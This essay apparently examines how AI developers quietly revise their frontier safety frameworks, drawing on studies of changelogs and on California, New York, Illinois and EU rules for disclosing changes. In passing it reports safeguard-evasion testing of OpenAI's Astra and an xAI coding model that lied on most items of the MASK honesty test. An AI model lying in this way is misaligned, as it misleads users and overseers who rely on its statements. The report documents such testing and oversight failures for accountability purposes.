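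Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on how the rule is read. OpenAI can argue that the rule only required it to specify safeguards, and that it paused any work that fell short of them. It also stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. A critic can reply that OpenAI continued some work on Astra although it had no published Critical standard on 7 August. OpenAI did not formally designate the model as Critical until 1 September, when many of the new controls were in place, so a clear breach is hard to establish. But OpenAI decided which safeguards were sufficient within a month of its first warning, as the release approached. That timing invites the same suspicion as Anthropic's in May 2025.

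It is also unclear whether Astra would have passed the 2023 rule. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That result doesn't translate into a rating of medium or high, and OpenAI no longer publishes a rating with safeguards in place. The company planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users, which could also have helped it pass, since OpenAI counted restricted access as a possible safeguard in 2023.

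In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it wanted before major training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical still stand.

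### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%.

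Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the versions. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One of them covers AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of the framework described this as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

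Suppose that progress on some scale averaged 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to 15 in 2025 and is now 22. The current pace is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 average, so it exceeds the earlier example of a doubling. But if "historical rates" means the pace in 2025, the increase is only about 1.5 times, and Google DeepMind could reasonably say that this isn't substantial. It could also decide that 1.5 times is enough, which would make the new threshold stricter than the old one. The change therefore makes the threshold less precise but doesn't necessarily weaken it. It also makes it harder to predict when any protections that depend on the threshold, such as better security for model weights, will start, even if the protections themselves stay the same.

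Stelling and colleagues found several other changes between the two versions:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons threshold | Refers to particular kinds of help, such as dual-use scientific protocols | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyber thresholds | Two, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring |
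| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | How much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models can help justify its release |

The merger of the two cyber thresholds into one is easy to spot. The changes to the research and weapons thresholds are harder to notice, because the framework still has Critical Capability Levels in both areas. The provision on competitors resembles the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. It could matter more than any single definition, because it lets Google DeepMind loosen its requirements at a threshold without moving the threshold.

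### xAI's move from "would" to "may"

At xAI, Stelling and colleagues mainly found changes to the company's promises rather than to the content of a named level. xAI used "would" for many of its commitments in its February 2025 framework but "may" in the August version. It had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify".

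xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that it had included in the earlier text. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. This is potentially more serious than the softer verbs, because outsiders can check a model against a specific threshold. In xAI's defence, the February text was a draft, and people publish drafts partly to find out what needs changing. But a threshold that disappears a month after a model exceeds it needs an explanation.

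Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they identified at either company. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which published version 3 of its policy with extensive reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

### Changed wording and changed practice

The researchers warned that a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a change in practice. Google DeepMind's three councils may still meet, and xAI may still hire outside red teams. A company could strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document. Firm wording doesn't guarantee good conduct either. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

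The scores don't show whether the companies changed what they do, because the researchers assessed only the published frameworks. The researchers also deliberately scored discretionary language lower, so replacing "would" with "may" lowers a score whatever the company does. They compared versions at only two companies, chosen because they happened to revise their frameworks during the study. Two companies are too few to show how common such changes are.

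Softer wording, however, narrows what counts as a breach. A delay in notifying law enforcement could have broken xAI's February commitment, but not its August one.

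## How much of a revision the developer's own account reveals

Headlines often describe changes to AI safety policies as quiet, whether a company deleted a commitment without notice or documented a change that few people read about. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) is about promises that Anthropic made to the Biden administration in 2023 and later deleted from its site. Lovely's article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, is about the dropped promise to define ASL-4, a change that Anthropic had listed in its changelog. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols.

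### Published, announced and identifiable changes

A developer publishes a change when it puts the new text where anyone can read it. It announces the change when it also tells readers that something is different. The change is identifiable if someone who reads only the announcement can tell which commitment changed and in which direction.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gives examples of a vague account and a clear one. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its change log described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the interval changed but could easily assume that it got shorter. Meta, by contrast, wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a large and unmistakable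 weakening.

A reader looking for a change can miss it even when the developer has disclosed it. After publishing his article, Lovely clarified that Anthropic's web page of past versions described the revision without flagging that it removed the ASL-4 promise, but that a less prominent PDF linked from the page discussed the removal.

A developer can also announce a change without leaving readers a way to check it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as designed to satisfy California's AI safety law. Its changelog covers four versions, but Zhu found only the newest on the framework's hosting site. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the earlier text, nobody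 outside Anthropic can tell whether the tiers became looser or stricter.

### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of what had changed. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

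The unit of the study is a commitment, meaning any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". Zhu followed each commitment from the old version to the new one, looked for new commitments, and gave each of the resulting 710 entries one of six outcomes:

- retained
- strengthened
- weakened
- removed
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations
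- added

A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording the commitment without changing its strength is not a material change.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the reader would learn that it happened and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or a specific enough group of commitments, but not the direction or substance. It is silent if the account does neither. The silent revision rate has two forms:

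strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer starts with 40 commitments. It keeps 24 as they were, weakens 9, removes 2, relocates 1, strengthens 4 and adds 4 new ones, which makes 20 material changes. Its changelog identifies 8 of them, mentions 7 vaguely and omits 5. The strict rate, which counts both the omitted and the vaguely mentioned changes, is (5 + 7) ÷ 20 = 60%. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted ones, is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%. The 35-point difference comes from the 7 vaguely mentioned changes, which a reader knows to look for but would have to find by comparing the two texts.

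### How many changes readers can identify

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the developer. Across those eight, Zhu counted 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict rule and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The 134 changes that were silent only under the strict rule were partially announced.

| Revision | Form of account | Words | Listed items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
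|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
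| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the unlisted changes are substantial. In 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI does not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its change log.

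Zhu's main example from Anthropic is the 2023 promise to pause. Version 2.0 replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", if necessary with temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog, where Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Calling the change silent seems right, but the example makes it look larger than it was. Zhu separately records that version 2.2 still had a narrower pause on training.

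Developers pointed out changes to thresholds more often than they explained them. Only 18% of changes to triggers and thresholds were silent under the lenient rule, but 60% were under the strict one. When Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling from its threshold for automated research, for instance, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions, although the new threshold is less precise than the old one.

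The 64% figure excludes xAI because the rate can't be calculated for a developer that gives no account of its revisions. Zhu found 88 material changes across xAI's four revisions and no changelog, post or statement about any of them. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

One of xAI's unexplained changes removed a numerical limit. Gallagher recounts that in August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to such a model. Zhu found that by June 2026 the company had replaced the number with a general criterion for acceptable risk.

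### Lists, narratives and redlines

Itemised lists revealed slightly more than narrative blog posts, as one would expect. The strict rate was 61% for lists and 70% for narratives. Zhu reassigned the labels "list" and "narrative" among the eight pairs in every possible way and found a gap at least as large in 13% of cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is about 40 times as long as Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1, but it left a larger share of changes unidentified. Although Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, it didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance document.

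Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the rate always fell as the number of items rose). With eight pairs, that is suggestive at best. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items, but their strict rates were 86% and 48%. Dividing the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover also nearly eliminates the correlation, reducing it to −0.13. The strict rate probably depends on whether the items describe particular changes or themes.

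A redline avoids the problem of themes because it marks every edit. Anthropic is the only one of these companies that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for either of the two big rewrites. Zhu assumed a silent revision rate of zero for all five redlined revisions and tested that assumption on one of them, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. That revision made five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment, and the redline showed all five. A reader who had only the changelog and the web page would have missed two of them under the strict rule and one under the lenient rule.

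But the zero is generous, because Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two changes anywhere, and Zhu's strict rule normally requires a direction. One of them concerned which internal models a Risk Report has to cover. Someone with the redline can work out the direction by comparing the two wordings, but an account is supposed to save readers that work. Readers also have to separate out the redline's six purely editorial edits, which is manageable here but would be much harder in a complete rewrite.

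### Whether developers are quieter about weakenings

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 75% excludes 173 commitments that the developers added. With those included, the share is about 48%. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it was looser in one respect and stricter in another, but this makes little difference, because the share is still 70% without these mixed changes.

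Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu found the same tendency in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, in which strengthenings were more often silent.

This finding is weaker than it looks. Under the lenient rule there is no real difference between the two figures, 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear what the weakening was. Much of the pooled gap also comes from one revision. When Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, it left all six of its weakenings unidentified but only two of its ten strengthenings. Excluding that revision shrinks the gap from about 18 percentage points to 9.

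A developer could produce this pattern without trying to hide anything. People who write a changelog tend to describe what they set out to do, which may well have been to add a new kind of report rather than to drop an old promise. Zhu makes a similar point and draws no conclusion about intent. Either way, a reader who relies on the changelog will think the framework is somewhat stronger than it is.

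### Files replaced under the same version label

All of these revisions at least had a new version number or date. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with a different text under the same label or at the same address. As a result, two people can cite the same version of the same policy but be reading different documents.

Most of the replacements were harmless:

- Anthropic did this twice, once to add a link and once with a change to the table of contents.
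- Google DeepMind corrected a contributor's surname, and later added a page recording that it had fixed a link.
- OpenAI changed punctuation and removed a duplicated passage.
- Microsoft repaired garbled text.
- Magic, an AI coding company, updated the scores it used to justify a threshold but left the threshold alone.
- xAI removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from the organisations it had named as helping to choose topics for its bioweapons filter.

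The ninth file was Meta's, and it contained the only two changes that Zhu judged material. Meta had published version 1.1 of its framework in early February 2025, and by late March it had replaced that file with a different one, also labelled version 1.1. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that equalled the best existing ones without surpassing them. It had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model.

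A third edit to the same file is arguably material too. In its definition of a new kind of catastrophic risk, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g.", which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu did not count this edit, although the difference between a defining list and an illustrative one matters under the study's own rules.

Nine is a minimum because Zhu depended partly on copies that the Internet Archive happened to save, and any file replaced before someone saved it leaves no trace. To make future comparisons easier, Zhu published a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

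The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looks for such edits as they happen. Its AI Policy Watchtower logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. People of Color in Tech reported that the Midas Project had noticed Anthropic's deletion of the 2023 commitments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The Watchtower can't show how common unannounced edits are, because it doesn't count announced ones in the same way, but it can detect changes to web pages that aren't in Zhu's collection of frameworks.

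The group also checks whether companies follow their own policies. In September 2026 it argued that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

### How far to trust the percentages

No human other than Zhu checked the coding. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis about the answer, settled the doubtful cases. The later checks also used Claude models. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policy supplied 165 of the 392 changes behind the main figures, so independent human coders would be valuable. Zhu has released the material they would need.

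The checks that Zhu did run substantially changed one of the two headline numbers. Three fresh runs of the model differed from at least one of Zhu's codes on 249 of the 710 entries. After Zhu re-examined those entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Most of the corrections reclassified silent changes as partially announced, which lowers the lenient rate but leaves the strict rate unchanged. It is evidently hard to judge how specific a hint must be to count as a partial announcement.

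Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction. Their agreement on how well the developer had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. They had little effect on the totals, with strict rates of 52% and 55% on that sample against Zhu's 58%.

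The rates also depend on how finely one divides a policy. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three promises and mentions only the paragraph's topic, that can count as one poorly announced change or three. Zhu repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had identified any change in it. The strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

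Across these checks, the strict rate ranges from roughly a half to two-thirds, and the lenient rate from a fifth to a half. Every check supports the broad conclusion that a developer's account leaves out or blurs a large share of what changed. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable because most companies have only one revision in the sample. The study also has no benchmark from another industry, so it can't show whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

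The rate also gives every material change the same weight. A developer that clearly announced nine minor changes and hid the removal of its most important safeguard would score 10%.

### Whether the insider change was quiet

Greenblatt wrote in May 2025 that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened ASL-3 security. Zhu's study can't settle whether that was fair. The change from version 2.1 to 2.2 is one of the five revisions with a redline, so Zhu assigned it a rate of zero without tracing its commitments.

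Applying Zhu's definitions to footnote 11 gives a similar result for the main change, because someone who read only the changelog entry would know which standard changed and that it became weaker.

The redline shows both changes to the footnote, but a reader with only the changelog would miss one of them, because Anthropic didn't mention there that it had dropped ASL-4 as the milestone for further protection against insiders. If the footnote is treated as a single commitment, Anthropic announced the change, but if the promise about future work is treated as separate and material, Anthropic announced only one of the two changes.

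By this standard, the insider change was among the better-disclosed revisions of any company's framework. It is still reasonable to call it "quiet", because Anthropic described the revision as minor and did not mention it when activating ASL-3. The redline was also easy to overlook. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post had found the page of past versions but still had to ask where the redline was.

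The silent revision rate also measures whether readers can learn the direction of a change, but not whether they can learn its size. Readers of the changelog could not judge the size of this change because they had no definition of "sophisticated insider".

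## Whether an unchanged name misleads regulators and the public

A developer can publish every word of a change and still leave people with the wrong idea, because far more people hear the name of a safety level than read its footnotes. The argument that this happened with ASL-3 goes as follows:

1. People use the name as a summary of the protections a model has.
2. Anthropic changed those protections in a way that matters to them.
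3. News of the change did not reach them.
4. They therefore believe something false about the protections.

An unchanged name misleads only people whose belief about the level was specific enough to become false. Someone who thought before 14 May 2025 that ASL-3 covered engineers with access to the weights would be wrong to keep thinking so afterwards, while someone who took it to mean "fairly strict security" would not.

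Whether the name misleads people also depends on when they learned it. Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model eight days after narrowing the standard, so most people who have heard of ASL-3 probably learned of it under the new definition. But they could easily get its history wrong. The name dates from 2023, and when Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 in place, readers would naturally assume that it had passed a test it set itself in advance, although it had rewritten the insider part of that test the previous week.

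### Who uses the name as a summary

Nobody seems to have surveyed what people take "ASL-3" to mean, so the best evidence is how people write about it. Anthropic often leaves out the version number. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it described ASL-3 as a stricter set of safeguards than ASL-2 and said it had managed to implement the ASL-3 safeguards "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". It did not mention that it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before activating it.

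That omission could mislead an official who reasons that if one company could afford ASL-3, a government could ask the same of every large developer. Anthropic's experience supports this reasoning for the May 2025 standard. Anthropic may also have been able to afford the March 2025 standard, but its experience doesn't show that. The main success it described was its filters against misuse, which the footnote on insiders didn't affect.

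Members of the public who know the name probably use it as a rank, with 3 stricter than 2. This very coarse summary remained true after the May 2025 change. Large business customers have better sources, such as the security documents and audit results they can request from a supplier. The companies that distribute Claude have more reason to look up the definition, because it bears on their contracts with Anthropic.

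Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its employees treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. Employees need the detailed rules to build or test those safeguards, since a name alone isn't enough. Regulators enforcing a law also have to work from the text. But officials drafting a law or a speech may well start from summaries, and so may the journalists they read.

### Who has a reason to care about the change

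The change matters to anyone who would act or conclude differently if they knew about it. It mattered most to Anthropic's own staff, because it changed which weaknesses they could report as breaches of the policy. It would matter to a regulator checking compliance for the same reason.

Customers had the least at stake because the ASL-3 Security Standard protects model weights, not customers' files. The cloud companies are an exception if Anthropic counts some of their technicians as insiders.

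How much the unchanged name matters to the public depends on the threat. The narrower standard was probably still adequate against weapons threats, so most people lost little protection from those, but Anthropic did not show that it was adequate for models that automate research. Some people may also care whether a company keeps to the standards it sets itself, and to them the timing of the change matters even if nobody became less safe.

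### Who heard about it

Specialists heard quickly. Ryan Greenblatt criticised the change on 23 May 2025, nine days after it took effect.

The Anthropic employees who defended the policy in November 2025 also knew about the change, but one of them had misread the definition of a sophisticated insider because it was unclear. A new name for the level would not have prevented this mistake.

Customers and the public could learn of the change only by finding the changelog or following discussions among AI safety researchers. Anyone who read only the 22 May announcement could find the new boundary in a footnote, but could not tell that it had changed. No American state yet had a law in force on these frameworks, so Anthropic had no duty under such a law to tell a state regulator.

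The argument is therefore strongest for people who know more than the general public but less than specialists, such as policy advisers, reporters and safety-minded buyers. They may know that ASL-3 is supposed to stop employees from stealing the weights, but may not compare footnotes between versions. There may not be many of them, but they matter because other people get their summaries from them.

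### Whether publication is enough

Anthropic can reply that it hid nothing. It published a changelog entry and a redline, and within nine days an outsider had criticized the change in detail. This is a good answer to a charge of concealment. It also suggests how news of a change can spread without everyone reading the footnotes. Similarly, few shareholders read a company's full accounts, but analysts do, and the share price comes to reflect what they find.

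When a financial analyst finds a problem, a number that ordinary investors look at may fall, but Greenblatt's criticism changed nothing that an ordinary reader would see, because Claude Opus 4 was still an ASL-3 model. The criticism also came a day after the release, too late for anyone who formed a view of the model on launch day. And it depended on one knowledgeable person having time to check, which the public can't count on for every revision by a dozen companies.

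### Whether a level names a role or a list

Another reply is that "ASL-3" has always meant whatever protections Anthropic requires at the time for models of a certain ability, rather than a fixed list. On this view it works like "the minimum wage", a phrase that keeps its meaning when the figure changes, and nobody who understands this is deceived when the requirements change. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement gives this some support, since it described ASL-3 as the safeguards "needed for more capable AI models", which states a purpose without listing controls.

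People who use the name this way don't form a false belief. Under either footnote, Claude Opus 4 was supposed to have the protections Anthropic required of it. But that is much less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic both sets the ASL-3 requirement and has to meet it, unlike employers, who have to pay a minimum wage set by a legislature. An outsider who doesn't know the requirement learns only that Anthropic is satisfied it has met its own standard.

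Anthropic doesn't always use the term in this sense either. In version 3.4, it promises to keep its "ASL-3 protections" at least as strong, which only makes sense if the name refers to a particular set of measures. So the reply holds for only some sentences about ASL-3, and readers have to tell from context which ones.

### Whether the alternative is to freeze bad rules

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and it has good evidence that early rules can turn out badly. It found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it then supported were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by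 the time the trial ended.

Few critics ask that the text of a level never change. The need to correct rules is a convincing answer to those who do, but it is irrelevant to whether a corrected rule should keep its old name or how prominently the developer should mark the difference.

In the same announcement, Anthropic came close to accepting the critics' point. It worried that a single company could not meet the security requirements it had in mind for higher levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It restructured the policy instead.

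Anthropic therefore recognises that a level's name creates expectations about its content, and that a company can fail to meet them without breaking a rule. The footnote on insiders did not necessarily do so, because excluding one group of thieves from those ASL-3 must guard against was a much smaller step than setting easy requirements for ASL-5 would have been.

### What the law requires when a developer changes its framework

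In May 2025 Anthropic's framework was a voluntary promise. Since then three American states have passed laws on such frameworks. The first, *California SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Legislators in the other two states copied much of California's wording. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

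Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing is optional and that developers may show compliance in other ways.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
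| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | On signing; the Commission can enforce the underlying rules since August 2026 |
| Changes that count | Material ones | Material ones | Material ones | Any update |
| What the developer must produce | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | The new text and a justification | A changelog on how and why the text changed, with a version number and date |
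| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Who must get it | The public | The public; a state office may also require a copy | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Duty to follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | Signatories commit to implementing it |

None of the three states requires a version number, a changelog or a comparison with the old text. A developer doesn't have to give notice before a change or keep the old version online.

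The states also leave "material" undefined, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. Anthropic called its May 2025 change minor. A company that sincerely thinks a change is minor may conclude that it owes the public no justification. Readers can easily miss that the duty to justify changes covers only material ones. The online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes a duty to publish "any changes" to the framework, which is broader than California's actual requirement. Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) includes a timeline of the Illinois law for public-sector buyers that keeps "material" but mentions publication without the justification.

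If California's rule had applied in May 2025, a developer that changed its framework on 14 May would have had until 13 June to publish the new text and its reasons. It could have released a model on 22 May and explained the change 22 days later. Under the European deadline, counting from the same date, the AI Office would have had the new text by 21 May, the day before the release. Anthropic's own policy was stricter than either rule on this point, because it required the company to publish a new version before that version took effect.

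The European Code also sets something like a minimum standard. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks at an acceptable level, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A signatory that weakened a level too far could therefore fail to meet that standard, even if it documented the change well. The American clauses mostly require developers to describe their approach. Under California's law, for example, a framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from theft "by internal or external parties", but the developer decides how much protection to promise against insiders.

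### How a redefinition changes the legal duty

All three states hold a developer to the framework it wrote. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A developer therefore changes its legal duty when it edits its framework. Suppose a company's framework promises to mitigate most insider risk, and its security team finds that any of 200 engineers could copy the weights unnoticed. The company may be in violation. If it then narrows the promise to exclude those engineers, the weakness is no longer a violation from that day, and the company has thirty days to publish the new wording with a justification. It would presumably still be liable for the period before the change, since none of the three laws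 lets it amend the framework retroactively.

The edit also affects what employees can safely report. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they tell the attorney general about a suspected violation of the law, including a breach of the company's framework. Once the company has narrowed the framework, an employee who reports the 200 engineers can't rely on that ground. She is still protected if she has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, but that is much harder to judge than whether a company has kept a written promise.

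From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to report each year on whether a developer has substantially complied. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents, and compliance includes following the rule on material modifications, so the auditor could catch a change that the developer never justified. But Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline", and the Illinois law doesn't expressly require a comparison with earlier versions.

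The drawback of letting developers write their own standard is that the more a company promises, the more it can be fined for. Legislators still had a reason to allow it, since a fixed list of controls would soon be out of date and no state could easily amend its law each time attackers learned something new. A company that writes its own rules at least has to follow them until it publicly replaces them.

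It is less clear whether keeping the name could itself be illegal. All three states forbid a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general could argue that a company misleads the public if it narrows what a level requires and then announces that it has met that level without mentioning the change. The company would probably have a good defence if, like Anthropic in May 2025, it had already published the new definition and repeated its limits in the announcement. The laws also exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A claim to have met "the standard we set in 2023" would be much riskier, because it would be false if the standard had changed.

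### Whether justifying a change means listing it

Zhu argues that legislators should have asked developers for a list of what changed in a framework rather than a justification for why it changed. A developer could write that it had revised its security section "to reflect a better understanding of the threat" and give a reason without identifying a single commitment it had changed. Zhu concludes that neither California nor the EU requires developers to identify each change.

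The state laws require a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish "a justification for that modification". The singular suggests one explanation for the revision as a whole. An attorney general might argue that a developer can't justify a modification without first identifying it. But nothing in the text clearly prevents a developer from making forty changes and publishing a justification that covers only their three main themes.

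Zhu's claim is less convincing for Europe. Signatories to the Code have to explain how the framework changed as well as why, and an account of how a document changed ought to include the changes. Zhu answers that a general description could satisfy the word "how", and it could if the AI Office accepts it. But a strict official could reasonably say that an entry like Microsoft's, which gave a reason for changing an interval without saying whether it got longer or shorter, doesn't explain how the text changed. The Code is better described as ambiguous than as lacking a duty to list changes. METR's (2025) template for drafting a framework under the Code has a separate changelog section, but that doesn't settle how much detail the changelog needs.

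The AI Office is also better placed than the public, because it receives each successive version and doesn't have to depend on the developer's description. Zhu points out that it already has what it needs to compare the versions and work out how much each signatory left unidentified.

Zhu also looked for signs that the new laws had made developers more forthcoming. The share of changes that readers could not fully identify was no lower in revisions made after California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 than in earlier ones. Zhu doesn't claim cause and effect, since the comparison is between three earlier revisions and five later ones. Two of the later revisions weaken the test further. One came from Naver, a South Korean company that California's law may not cover. The other was version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, and Anthropic had by then named a different document as the one that satisfies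 the law.

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

That document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic introduced in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Anthropic said it would serve as the company's framework for that law and other regulatory requirements. The RSP would remain a voluntary policy, reflecting what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

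If Anthropic's division between the RSP and its compliance document holds, it can redefine "ASL-3" in the RSP without changing its legal duties in California, which change only when it edits the compliance document. People who learn that California now holds developers to their published frameworks may therefore assume that ASL-3 has become legally binding, when the binding text is a less familiar document that sorts risks into numbered tiers with different labels.

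Anthropic's division may not settle which of its policies the law covers. California defined a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the RSP seems to fit that description too. An attorney general might argue that a company can't choose which of its safety policies the law applies to. Regardless, the ban on misleading statements covers what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk in either document.

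The changelog of the compliance framework, which Zhu reproduces, shows that revisions to the RSP often reached it after a delay:

| Version | Date | Change, according to the changelog | Recent RSP revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version | None |
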